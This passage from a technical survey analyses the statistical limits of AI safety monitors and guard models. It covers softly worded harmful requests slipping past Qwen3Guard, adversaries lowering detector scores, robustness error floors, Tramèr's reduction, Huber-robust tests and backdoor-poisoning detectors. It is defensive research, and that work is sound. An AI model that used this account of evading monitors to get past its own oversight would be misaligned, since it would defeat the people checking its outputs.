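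These results undermine the use of the Karlin–Rubin theorem for such scores. Suppose bluntness adds to the score, so a softly worded grave request has a mean score of 1 and a bluntly worded milder one has a mean score of 2. A threshold of 2.33 catches 9% of the grave requests and 37% of the milder ones. The threshold is still the best test of whether the mean is above zero, but the mean no longer measures severity. People who want to evade the monitor can choose soft wording, but Karne found the gap without any attacker searching for it.

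A low score for a softly worded request may still be reasonable. Karne's experiment kept the intent the same, but a monitor has only the text. If soft wording is more common among harmless senders, the likelihood ratio is lower for softly worded requests. The retraining experiment helps to show whether the monitor had reached the limit of what can be inferred from the text. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on different training data, reset its threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat, and tested it on 105 new requests that the target model answered in their softest wording. The last column shows false positives on XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain words associated with harm.

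| Training data | Recall on answered requests | False positives, softly worded harmless prompts | False positives, harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests at three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

Because soft wording appeared only in harmful requests, the guard learned to treat softness as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests at all three levels mostly removed that error and left recall at 89%, so the text contained much more information than the original guard had used. But the added requests came from ordinary chat, and the guard still flagged 9.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts. A further version was also trained on harmless requests containing words associated with harm, with a penalty for changes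 to the guard's scores on harmless text. It flagged 4.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, with a recall of 88%.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Whether a request leads to harm also depends on the model that answers it. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and used an AI judge to label the 41,944 responses. The prompt's label matched the response's label only 50.46% of the time, with a κ of 0.06. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18.

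Prompt labels can be informative despite the low agreement. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful, so agreement could not have exceeded about 51%. The figures imply that over 95% of the harmful responses followed prompts labelled malicious, although only about 7% of the responses to such prompts were harmful. Blocking every prompt with that label would therefore prevent nearly all the harm in this dataset, but it would also prevent many safe answers. Some of the labels refer to prompt injection, an attempt to override a model's instructions, which need not involve a request for harmful content.

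Mishra and colleagues then trained five classifiers on prompts and responses together. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which would be about 0.036 for random guessing on their test set. Four of the classifiers scored between 0.38 and 0.51 when given only the prompt, and between 0.65 and 0.71 when also given the response. The fifth classifier's score rose from 0.052 to 0.885. This comparison favours responses, because none of the classifiers had trained on prompts alone. The first 30% of a response was enough to reach about 85–95% of the full-response score, so a monitor could stop many harmful answers early.

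Yuan and colleagues apply the same idea to training the model. Their method computes the reward by multiplying a score for helpfulness by a score for safety, instead of rewarding the model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. The safety score is 1 for an answer that follows the policy, 0 for a severe violation and somewhere in between for a borderline one. The model can earn a high reward on a dual-use request by giving a general answer without operational detail, and nobody has to determine the sender's intent.

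In a controlled comparison, a model trained with this method was safer on dual-use prompts than a model trained to refuse, and about as safe on malicious ones. Yuan and colleagues also graded how severe the remaining failures were. On prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of the unsafe answers from OpenAI's earlier model o3 were moderately or highly severe, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5, which was trained with the new method. The two models differ in many other ways, so the method may not explain the whole difference. A policy still has to specify how much detail is too much, and Yuan and colleagues' main safety measure required graders to label each borderline answer safe or unsafe.

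Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, try to reduce the number of borderline answers that reach a filter. They assume that the value of passing an answer never rises as its harm score increases, and that the value of blocking it never falls. With the best threshold, the operator always takes the more valuable option, so the system does worst at the threshold, where the two values are equal. A monotone likelihood ratio is one of the conditions they use to justify the assumption about blocking.

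They therefore trained models with an extra reward for answers whose scores were far from the threshold in either direction. An AI judge rated the harmfulness of the answers that passed the filter, and the average rating fell for all four models, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5-7B. Helpfulness rose or showed no significant change. But the extra reward depends only on the filter's confidence, so a harmful answer that the filter confidently rates as safe gets the same extra reward as one that is safe.

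### Training on boundary cases

Developers can also collect more training data from the region where errors are most likely. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report by Astroware AI, describes a guard model trained on matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. For each of many harmful subcategories, the developers generated harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller version had an average false positive rate of 4.3% and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts. The company reviewed the failures and attributed most of the apparent misses to wrong benchmark labels. But some of those labels may reflect a stricter policy than the company's, and a review based on the company's own policy would count them as wrong.

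Ferrao and colleagues tested the value of better labels by keeping the prompts and the training method fixed. Replacing the original labels with the students' labels raised the average F1 score on held-out data from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding a one-sentence description of each sender's apparent intent raised it to 0.822. These gains are small given that more than a quarter of the labels had changed, but the test data had their own labels, which may have followed a different policy.

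Boundary data can also make a guard worse. Karne took 1,350 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones from a benchmark of excessive refusals and added them to a training set with the harmful requests in their original wording. Recall on answered requests fell from 42% to 4%. Many of the added prompts were indirect, and the training set contained few indirect prompts labeled harmful, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe. When Karne added the same prompts to training data that included harmful and harmless requests at all three levels, recall on answered requests stayed at 91%, but average recall on 24 other benchmarks fell from 55% to 44%, its level before any retraining.

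## How much can an adversary gain by moving cases into the overlap?

The Neyman–Pearson lemma treats the distribution of harmful cases as fixed. This assumption fails when an adaptive adversary chooses harmful cases based on how the detector works. The distribution then depends on the detector, but a likelihood-ratio test is optimal only for the distribution its designer assumed.

### When the harmful distribution responds to the test

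In the running example, a threshold of 2.33 catches 75% of harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate. Suppose an adversary can lower the score of any harmful case by up to 1 without making it less harmful. Harmful cases that would have scored between 2.33 and 3.33 can now go undetected, so the share caught falls from 75% to 37%. To catch 75% again, the operator must lower the threshold to 1.33, which raises the false positive rate from 1% to 9%.

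A different rule cannot recover the loss. The adversary could lower every harmful score by exactly 1, which changes the harmful distribution from N(3,1) to N(2,1). By the lemma, no rule with a 1% false positive rate catches more than 37% of cases from that distribution. The threshold at 2.33 catches at least 37% whatever the adversary does, so it is still minimax optimal, but its guaranteed detection rate is about half what it was without the adversary.

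Fitting a new likelihood ratio to past attacks can be a mistake. If the adversary lowers each score only as far as necessary, many harmful cases end up just below 2.33. A rule fitted to those cases would flag scores in that narrow band, which the adversary could then avoid too.

Some optimal rules are much easier to evade than a threshold. In the earlier example with Cauchy distributions, the likelihood-ratio rule flagged only values between about 3.1 and 3.5. An adversary who can lower scores by 0.4 can move every harmful case out of that band, so the rule catches none of them. The one-sided threshold was far from optimal in that example, but it still catches 1.1% of harmful cases against this adversary.

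### An error floor from pairs of cases

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derived the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve against an adversary with a limited ability to alter cases. The adversary receives a case, knows its true class, and may replace it with any other case in a permitted neighbourhood. The classifier sees only the replacement. Unlike someone planting a backdoor, this adversary does not alter the training data.

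Suppose an adversary can turn either a harmless message A or a harmful message B into the same message C. A classifier has to give C one label, so it will be wrong about either A or B. If 100 harmless and 100 harmful messages contain 60 separate pairs like this, every classifier gets at least 60 of the 200 messages wrong, an error rate of 30%. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that the largest possible number of separate pairs gives the exact minimum number of errors if the classifier can be any rule. If the classifier is restricted to a class such as linear rules, the minimum may be higher.

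The proof uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Here, matching a harmless case with a harmful one costs nothing if they are close enough to form a pair, and 1 otherwise. The lowest average cost is

TV_r = min over all matchings of P(distance between X₀ and X₁ > r),

where X₀ is a harmless case, X₁ is the harmful case matched with it, and r is the greatest distance at which two cases form a pair. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, calls this quantity the adversarial total variation. With r = 0 it is the ordinary total variation distance. If harmless and harmful cases are equally common, the error floor is

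½(1 − TV_r),

which is the earlier limit on balanced accuracy with TV_r in place of TV.

The value of r depends on which cases can move. If both harmful and harmless cases can move by up to ε, they can meet in the middle, so r = 2ε. Bhagoji and colleagues use this version, and *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a simpler proof. But people who send harmless messages usually have no reason to disguise them, and if only harmful cases move, r = ε. Dohmatob also counts pairs within ε, so floors from different papers may not be comparable even when the budget has the same name.

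An adversary can make the floor high even when the two classes don't overlap beforehand. Suppose harmless scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and harmful ones are uniform between 1.5 and 2.5. A threshold at 1.25 makes no errors. But if an adversary can lower harmful scores by 1, half of the harmful cases can be moved into the harmless range, and the floor rises to 25%. The separability assumption therefore rules out errors against an adversary only if the gap between the classes is wider than the adversary can shift the scores.

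Pydi and Jog calculated the minimum error rate for two Gaussians with equal variances. The adversary's best strategy is to shift the whole harmful distribution towards the harmless one, which increases their overlap. A threshold halfway between the new means then makes only the errors that this overlap makes unavoidable, so neither side can do better. The table applies this result to the running example, where only the harmful scores move.

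| Largest reduction in a harmful score | Caught at a 1% false positive rate | False positive rate needed to catch 75% | Adversarial total variation | Error floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1% | 0.87 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 3% | 0.79 | 11% |
| 1 | 37% | 9% | 0.68 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 20% | 0.55 | 23% |
| 2 | 9% | 37% | 0.38 | 31% |
| 3 | 1% | 75% | 0 | 50% |

### The floor and a detector's own loss

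A particular detector can do much worse than the floor. Dohmatob warns against confusing the floor with the error that the ordinary optimal classifier makes under attack. When harmful scores can fall by 1, the floor is 16%, and reaching it requires a threshold of 1. The threshold of 1.5, which minimises errors when there is no adversary, has an average error of 19%, and the threshold of 2.33, chosen to limit false positives, has an average error of 32%.

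The gap can be much larger when a detector combines many weak signals, as a linear probe may do. Bhagoji and colleagues showed that for Gaussian classes with equal covariances, some linear rule is always optimal against the adversary, but that its direction can depend on the adversary's budget. If the adversary can change every feature by up to a fixed amount, it can erase any difference between class means that is smaller than that amount, so the best rule ignores those features.

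For example, suppose one feature separates the classes by 3 standard deviations, 100 others separate them by 0.6 each, and all the features are independent. Without an adversary, linear discriminant analysis uses all 101 features and makes errors on only 0.04% of cases. If an adversary can lower every feature of a harmful case by up to 0.6 standard deviations, the same detector misses 99% of harmful cases with its threshold unchanged. Resetting the threshold brings its average error down to 30%. A rule that uses only the strong feature has an average error of 12%, the lowest any detector can achieve against this adversary, but without an adversary it makes more than a hundred times as many errors as the full detector.

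When the variances are unequal, moving cases also changes which rule is best. If harmless cases follow N(0,1) and harmful ones N(0,9), the rule with the fewest errors when no cases move flags values more than 1.57 from zero. Pydi and Jog give the best rule when cases of both kinds can move. If they can move by up to 0.5, this rule flags values more than 2.24 from zero and has an error rate of 36%, compared with 40% for the first rule.

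### Floors computed for image datasets

Since 2019, researchers have compared these floors with the performance of trained image classifiers. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in three standard datasets. They used a matching algorithm to find the largest set of cross-class pairs in which the two images were within twice the budget of each other and no image appeared in more than one pair. They then trained neural networks to be robust, using adversarially altered images. The networks' error remained above the floor, and the gap grew with the budget. On CIFAR-10, training failed at budgets beyond a Euclidean distance of 1.5, although the floor reached chance only at a much larger budget.

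*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to more than two classes, where an adversary may be able to turn three or more images into the same one. The gap was larger than in the earlier two-class work. On planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, a robustly trained network misclassified about 60% of images at a budget where the floor was close to zero. The test used the training images themselves, so a failure to generalise can't explain the gap. Dai and colleagues suggest that the network may have been unable to represent a better rule, or training may have failed to find one.

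*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) derives floors for other measures of loss, including cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A floor on the error rate also holds for cross-entropy, but it is loose. The paper's method gave tighter floors in a small test with 50 images of each of four handwritten digits. Considering only groups of two or three classes made little difference at small budgets.

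A low floor computed from a dataset is weak evidence that robust detection is possible in general. The calculation uses only the images in the sample, and two random images are rarely close together. With a budget of zero, the computed floor is zero whenever no two images are identical, even if the underlying distributions overlap heavily. On average, a floor computed from a sample is lower than the true floor. More data would reduce this error, but Dohmatob points out that the number of examples needed for a good estimate typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

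### Tramèr's reduction

A system can defend against altered inputs by detecting the alteration and refusing to answer, rather than by classifying them correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that, if computing time is ignored, detection can at most double the size of the alterations a system withstands. Many researchers had expected detection to be easier than correct classification.

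The theorem concerns detectors, which here are classifiers that can also reject an input. A detector is robust on an input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr uses a detector that is robust at ε to build an ordinary classifier that is robust at ε/2. Given an altered input, the new classifier runs the detector and uses its label if there is one. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives that input.

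Suppose an adversary has moved x by at most ε/2. The search is certain to find an input the detector accepts, because x itself is within range and is accepted. Whatever input it finds lies within ε/2 of the altered input, and so within ε of x. The detector is robust at that distance and has accepted the input, so its label must be correct. The argument resembles the result that a code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

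The search makes this classifier far too slow to use, but it needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr argues that the result is therefore a useful check on published claims. The best robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power, since adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. A slow classifier that greatly outperformed them with no extra data would therefore be surprising.

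Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. For each one, he estimated the robust accuracy that its reported results implied and compared it with that of the best known classifier at half the distance. For 12 of the 14, the results implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. The table shows six of the claims, and its last column gives the best results known to Tramèr in 2022.

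| Dataset | Largest change allowed to an image | Accuracy implied by the detector's results | Best classifier at half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Euclidean distance 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| MNIST | Euclidean distance 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in each pixel value | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 in each pixel value | at least 76% | 30% |
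| ImageNet | 2/255 in each pixel value | at least 30% | 55% |

The fourth and sixth rows are the exceptions. The second row is implausible even without the comparison, because a distance of 8.9 is greater than the average distance between an MNIST image and the nearest image of a different digit. If a detector correctly labels an image of a different digit within that distance, it has also accepted a permitted alteration of the original image and given it the wrong label.

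The reduction does not prove that the 12 claims were false, since the researchers might have made a breakthrough without noticing. Tramèr thinks errors in evaluation are more likely. Most of the researchers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, which measures performance on one harmful distribution rather than the worst one within the budget. Later tests with stronger attacks refuted many of these claims. By contrast, results for methods with proven guarantees closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best proven accuracy was 39% for a classifier at 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255.

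A similar argument applies to a guard model that can only pass or block a message. Suppose it passes harmless messages and blocks every version of a harmful message within distance ε. We can build a classifier that labels a message harmless if the guard passes anything within ε/2 of it, and harmful otherwise. This classifier is correct even if someone has altered a message of either kind by up to ε/2. A claim that a guard resists disguised requests is therefore also a claim about robust classification.

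### Text and activations

These results are harder to apply to language models because there is no agreed measure of how far an adversary can move a request. Tramèr's proof requires a true distance, for which going from A to C is never longer than going through B. The number of inserted, deleted and replaced words is such a distance, so the theorem holds for it. But adding one "not" can reverse a request's meaning, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and preserve the meaning. A guard that is robust to five changed words may therefore offer little protection against paraphrases. To check claims about guard models the way Tramèr checked image detectors, researchers would also need reliable robustness results for text classifiers at half the distance claimed for the guard.

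The argument from pairs doesn't require a measure of distance. Bhagoji and colleagues allow any rule about which replacements are possible, so the neighbourhood of a harmful request could be every text that would obtain the same harmful answer. If harmless users also send one of those texts, the harmful request and the harmless one form a pair. Some dual-use requests form pairs without any rewording. It is difficult to list the possible replacements and estimate how often harmless users send them.

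Image researchers usually assume that a small change to an image doesn't change its true label, but rewording a harmful request may make it harmless. Pydi and Jog distinguish between judging a classifier by the label of the original case and judging it by the true label of the altered one. Under the second definition, passing a request that has become harmless is not an error, so an error floor that counts such requests as harmful is too high.

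In the running example, 25% of unaltered harmful requests score below the threshold of 2.33 and pass. If an adversary alters every harmful request so that its score falls by 1, 63% pass, but the adversary gains only if more than 40% of the altered requests keep their harmful use. An adversary who knows the scores could do better by altering only the requests that score between 2.33 and 3.33, which make up 38% of harmful requests. If half of those stay useful, 44% of all harmful requests succeed.

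So far, no score could fall by more than 1, but an adversary with a fixed amount of time to spend on many requests might instead face a limit on the average reduction. Lowering each harmful score only as far as the threshold takes an average reduction of 0.82, so an adversary with an average budget of 1 could get every harmful request through. With a limit of 1 per request, the detector still caught 37% of them. Pydi and Jog prove that an adversary with an average budget is always at least as powerful as one with the same budget for each case.

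Distances between activations are easy to calculate but may have little to do with what an adversary can do, because the adversary chooses words and the model turns them into activations. Many points close to a harmful request's activations may correspond to no text, and a floor that lets the adversary use them may be too high. A small change in wording could also move the activations a long way, and a floor based on a small distance would then be too low. A valid floor would have to use the set of activations that harmful texts can produce.

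Until someone can define that set, we can't tell exactly how much of a measured drop in detection comes from the floor and how much comes from the detector's own weaknesses. Retraining can still show that part of the drop was avoidable, as it did in Karne's experiment with softly worded requests.

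## Can robust statistics replace the missing assumptions?

Statisticians have long worked with data that mostly follow a known distribution but include exceptions nobody can describe. *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965) adapted the likelihood-ratio test to such data. Its contamination model assumes that a fraction ε of the observations comes from an arbitrary, unknown distribution, while the rest follow the distribution the designer specified. A developer who adopts this model still has to describe typical harmless and harmful cases, but not the exceptions.

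### Two odd scores out of ten

Suppose a monitor scores ten steps of an AI agent's work. The scores are independent draws from N(0,1) if the agent is harmless, or from N(3,1) if it is harmful. The log-likelihood ratio is the sum of 3x − 4.5 over the ten scores x, and a positive total favours the hypothesis that the agent is harmful.

If eight scores equal 3 and two equal −10, the eight contribute +4.5 each and the two contribute −34.5 each. The total is −33, so the test classifies the agent as harmless, although eight of the ten scores are typical of a harmful one. A score of −10 is extremely improbable under both hypotheses, but it is about 10¹⁵ times more probable under N(0,1), so the test treats it as overwhelming evidence that the agent is harmless.

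Huber's solution limits how much any one observation can contribute. If we clip each contribution to between −3 and +3, the eight high scores add 24, the two low ones subtract 6, and the total of +18 favours harm. Clipping here treats every score above 2.5 as 2.5 and every score below 0.5 as 0.5.

### The least favourable pair

Many rules besides clipping would limit the influence of outliers, but Huber proved that clipping is minimax optimal if the designer sets the limits correctly. The set of possible harmless distributions contains every mixture (1 − ε)P₀ + εH, where P₀ is the assumed harmless distribution and H can be any distribution. The harmful set is built in the same way from P₁, the assumed harmful distribution.

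The proof finds the member of each set that makes the two hardest to tell apart, which statisticians call the least favourable pair. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, give the densities. The harmless one is

q₀(x) = (1 − ε)p₀(x) where p₁(x)/p₀(x) < c″, and (1 − ε)p₁(x)/c″ elsewhere.

The worst contamination of harmless data therefore consists of observations that look harmful, spread so that the likelihood ratio never exceeds c″. Symmetrically, the harmful density q₁ equals (1 − ε)p₁(x) where the original ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) is above a lower limit c′, and c′(1 − ε)p₀(x) elsewhere. Each density must integrate to 1, which determines c′ and c″. Dividing q₁ by q₀ gives the original likelihood ratio, clipped to lie between c′ and c″.

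This pair is the worst case for any alarm that requires a ratio above some t between the two limits. If a fraction ε of observations is arbitrary, the false positive rate is highest when all the arbitrary ones land in the alarm region, which gives (1 − ε)P₀(ratio > t) + ε. The density q₀ produces exactly this rate, and q₁ likewise produces the highest rate of missed harm. So no other members of the two sets cause more errors, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other test does better against this pair. The result extends to any number of independent observations because high values of every clipped term, and therefore high totals, are as common as possible under q₀.

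In the running example, limits of ±3 on the log scale are correct for ε = 2.7%. A designer who expected 20% contamination, as in the ten scores above, would need limits of about ±1.13. With those limits, the total would be +6.8, which still favours harm.

### How much contamination is too much?

The theorem replaces the exact distribution for each class with a set of distributions, but the designer must still know the fraction ε and the distributions at the centres of the sets, P₀ and P₁. The two sets must also not overlap, since a distribution in both could belong to either the harmless or the harmful class.

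The sets overlap if some choice of H₀ and H₁ makes (1 − ε)P₀ + εH₀ equal to (1 − ε)P₁ + εH₁. H₀ then has to supply the probability that P₁ has and P₀ lacks. That missing probability adds up to the total variation distance (TV) between P₀ and P₁, or (1 − ε)TV after scaling, and the contamination has only ε to spend. H₁ has to supply the same amount in the other direction. Both can do so exactly when (1 − ε)TV ≤ ε, which means

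TV ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

With TV at 0.866, this happens once ε reaches 0.46. If 46% of the observations may be arbitrary, no test is guaranteed to do better than guessing, however many observations it uses.

Huber also considered a larger set: every distribution within total variation distance ε of the assumed one. This allows contamination to remove typical observations as well as add odd ones. Two such sets share a distribution when the total variation distance between their assumed distributions is at most 2ε, so in the running example the limit falls to 43%.

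### Tests that do not need ε

Developers rarely know ε, the share of their data that is contaminated. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, point out that ε cannot be estimated without assuming something about the contamination, and they propose a test that doesn't use ε. Let A be the set of possible observations that are more probable under P₀ than under P₁. The test measures what share of the actual observations falls in A and chooses the hypothesis under which the probability of A is closer to that share.

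In the running example, A contains all scores below 1.5, which make up 93.3% of harmless scores and 6.7% of harmful ones. The test is then a majority vote, in which each score above 1.5 counts as one vote for harm. The ten scores given earlier split eight votes to two.

As ε grows, Huber's clipping limits shrink towards zero, and the clipped test becomes a majority vote on which side of 1.5 each score lies. Voting is less accurate when the data are clean. With ten uncontaminated scores, the full likelihood-ratio test makes an error about once in a million times, and the vote about once in 7,500 if a coin toss settles ties. But if each score has a 20% chance of being contaminated in the worst possible way, the vote is wrong about 5% of the time, while the unclipped test can be wrong 89% of the time because one sufficiently extreme score can reverse its result.

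Chen, Gao and Ren prove that if TV exceeds 2ε, the test's two worst-case error rates add up to at most 4exp(−n(TV − 2ε)²/2) for n observations. At 20% contamination, 56 scores guarantee a total below 1%. The test doesn't require knowing ε, but it needs P₀ and P₁ to determine A.

A designer who prefers Huber's test has to guess ε, and *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) shows that a slightly wrong guess can greatly change the number of observations the test needs. The paper gives an example with three possible outcomes. Two are almost equally common under both hypotheses, while the third has probability 2ε under one and never occurs under the other, so without contamination, seeing it once would identify the true hypothesis. Contamination that can shift a fraction ε of each distribution can make the third outcome equally common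 under both. With slightly less contamination, the third outcome is still informative and the test needs far fewer observations.

The jump is large only when ε is tiny. The formula for the number of observations, which is accurate up to a constant factor, implies that reducing the contamination by a tenth divides that number by about 160 if ε is one in a million, but by only about 2.6 if ε is one in ten thousand.

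Overestimating ε therefore wastes observations, but underestimating it can be much worse. In the same example, a test designed for slightly too little contamination still counts the third outcome as evidence, and one of its error rates can approach 100% as observations accumulate.

### Attackers who see the data first

In Huber's model, each observation is contaminated independently. A real attacker might look at the whole dataset before choosing which observations to replace. Vallinayagam and colleagues proved that this helps the attacker little when the test is between two fixed distributions. The test needs at most a constant factor more observations than it would against independent contamination with a slightly larger ε.

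They also cite earlier work on testing whether a Gaussian in many dimensions has a mean of zero, where seeing the data helps the attacker much more. That problem is closer to detecting harm that might shift a model's activations in any direction.

### Outliers and modelling errors

Data can depart from a model in ways other than contamination. *Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Gül and Zoubir, 2015) distinguishes outliers from modelling errors, such as a slightly wrong shape or position for the whole distribution. For modelling errors, it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true density to the assumed one.

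KL divergence and contamination fraction can rank the same changes in the score distribution in opposite orders. If every harmful score falls by 1, the distribution changes from N(3,1) to N(2,1), and the KL divergence is 0.5. No contamination fraction below 100% covers this change, because N(2,1) has too few very high scores and contamination can only add observations. If 1% of harmful scores move to around −10, a contamination fraction of 1% covers the change, but the KL divergence is about 0.8.

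A developer who worries about modelling errors can't simply replace total variation distance with KL divergence in Huber's theorem. Gül (2026) explains in *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* that minimax tests exist for any number of observations when the sets of distributions are defined by contamination or total variation distance, but not when they are defined by KL divergence. With KL divergence, a minimax test exists for a single observation, but it decides some cases at random. Gül and Zoubir derive this test, in which the probability of an alarm rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the likelihood ratio moves between two limits. The test does not extend to several observations, for which the available guarantee holds only as their number grows without limit.

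### Watching a stream of observations

Huber's 1965 test also does not specify how to set the threshold for a chosen false positive rate. Saha and Ramdas solve this problem for monitors that run continuously. They use a running score that starts at 1 and, on harmless data, is never expected to rise at the next observation, whatever the contamination. If the alarm is set to go off when the score reaches 100, harmless data has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering it, even if the operator checks after every observation and the contamination depends on earlier observations. They also extend the method to composite hypotheses, where the assumed harmless and harmful distributions can each be one of many.

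In the running example, the product of the clipped likelihood ratios is a running score of this kind. It reaches 100 when the log-likelihood ratios add up to 4.6. Without clipping, one score of 3.04 is enough. Limits of ±3 raise the minimum to two observations, and limits of ±1.13 raise it to five, however extreme the observations are.

Minimax tests can also be slow when the actual harm is easier to detect than the least favourable case. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) avoids this problem for data with a finite number of possible outcomes, such as the type of tool an agent uses at each step. It treats every distribution within a chosen total variation distance of a known one as harmless, and aims to detect any other. After each observation, the method estimates the data's distribution from past observations, then clips the ratio between that estimate and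 the known distribution.

The method needs no model of harm, and in the long run the evidence grows as fast as if the designer had known the harmful distribution. But learning that distribution takes time. With ten possible outcomes and 1,000 observations, the guarantee allows the logarithm of the running score to fall short of the ideal by up to 49 on average, while an alarm requires the logarithm to reach 4.6. The method therefore suits long records better than single messages. It still requires a known harmless distribution and a choice of how far harmless data may deviate from it.

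### Masking in the reference data

Contamination can also affect the data that a developer uses to define normal behaviour. Suppose 90% of the reference scores follow N(0,1), but the other 10% come from undetected attacks and equal 10. The overall mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3.1. The attacks are 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a cut-off at three standard deviations misses all of them. It would miss more extreme attacks too, because they would increase the standard deviation further. At 10% contamination, attacks that share one score can never be more than three standard deviations from the mean.

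Statisticians call this effect masking. The usual remedy is to estimate the centre and spread with statistics that a minority of the data can't move far. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) recommends the median for the centre and the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median, for the spread. It multiplies this deviation by 1.4826 to match the standard deviation of Gaussian data, and notes that the median resists contamination of almost 50%. In the example, these two statistics place the attacks 8.6 units of spread from the centre.

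With several variables, outliers can mask themselves by distorting the estimated covariance matrix used in the Mahalanobis distance. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, illustrate this with measurements of 13 constituents in 59 Italian wines. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance flagged no wines, but with a robust estimate of the covariance, seven clearly stood out.

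The minimum covariance determinant estimator uses the subset of a given size, at least half the data, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures the volume of the cloud of points, so this is the most compact subset of that size. Checking every subset would take far too long, so the standard algorithm starts from a small random subset, computes its mean and covariance, keeps the points closest to that mean in Mahalanobis distance, and repeats. The determinant never rises between steps, but the search can stop at a subset that is not the best, so the algorithm tries many starting points.

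Robustness reduces precision when the data are clean. With ten Gaussian variables and subsets of half the data, the estimated variances are about as precise as ordinary estimates from 20% of the data. A second step, which brings back points close to the first estimate, raises this figure to 82%. Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five observations per variable, or over 20,000 examples for a layer of 4,096 activations. They describe a regularised version for smaller samples.

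A detector that uses a robust covariance matrix still needs an alarm threshold, and the usual one assumes Gaussian data. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the robust minimum covariance determinant estimator to detect unusual observations reaching an AI agent. It takes its threshold from the chi-squared distribution, which squared Mahalanobis distances follow if the data are Gaussian. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) warns that distances based on a robust covariance can depart from that distribution, and describes a correction that rescales them by their median. Hubert and colleagues also say that the usual threshold often flags too many points. The activations that Müller and Hein tested were not Gaussian, which makes a chi-squared threshold even less reliable.

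Robust covariance matters most for backdoor detectors, whose data an attacker has deliberately contaminated. SPECTRE uses a robust estimate, unlike the spectral signatures method. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* explains that rescaling by an ordinary covariance estimate removes the extra variance that the poison creates. All directions then have the same variance, so a search for the most variable one finds the poison only by luck. Even with a robust estimate, SPECTRE could not separate poisoned from clean examples on CIFAR-10 in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which tested an attack on methods that compress a training set into a few synthetic examples.

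All these estimators treat the majority of scores as normal. If the 10% of scores at 10 came from harmless customers who write in an unusual dialect, the median and its deviation would flag them just as clearly as they flagged the attacks.

### When a single case decides

Clipping is most useful when a detector adds up evidence from many observations, such as the steps of a task or the messages from one account. Many safety detectors instead judge each message by a single score. In the running example, the ±3 limits only affect scores below 0.5 or above 2.5. The threshold of 2.33 lies between those scores, so clipping doesn't change any of the detector's decisions.

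Contamination still weakens the guarantee. If 2.7% of harmless messages can have any score, they could all score above the threshold, which would raise the false positive rate from 1% to 3.7%. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the contaminated messages could score above the new one too. The only way to guarantee a 1% rate is to ignore some high scores at random. The table shows the best possible guarantee for a single score when the same fraction of harmless and harmful cases is contaminated.

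| Contaminated fraction | Limit on one observation's log-likelihood ratio | Harmful cases caught, guaranteed at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 75% |
| 0.1% | ±5.55 | 74% |
| 1% | ±3.82 | 46% |
| 2.7% | ±3.00 | 20% |
| 10% | ±1.84 | 6% |
| 20% | ±1.13 | 3% |

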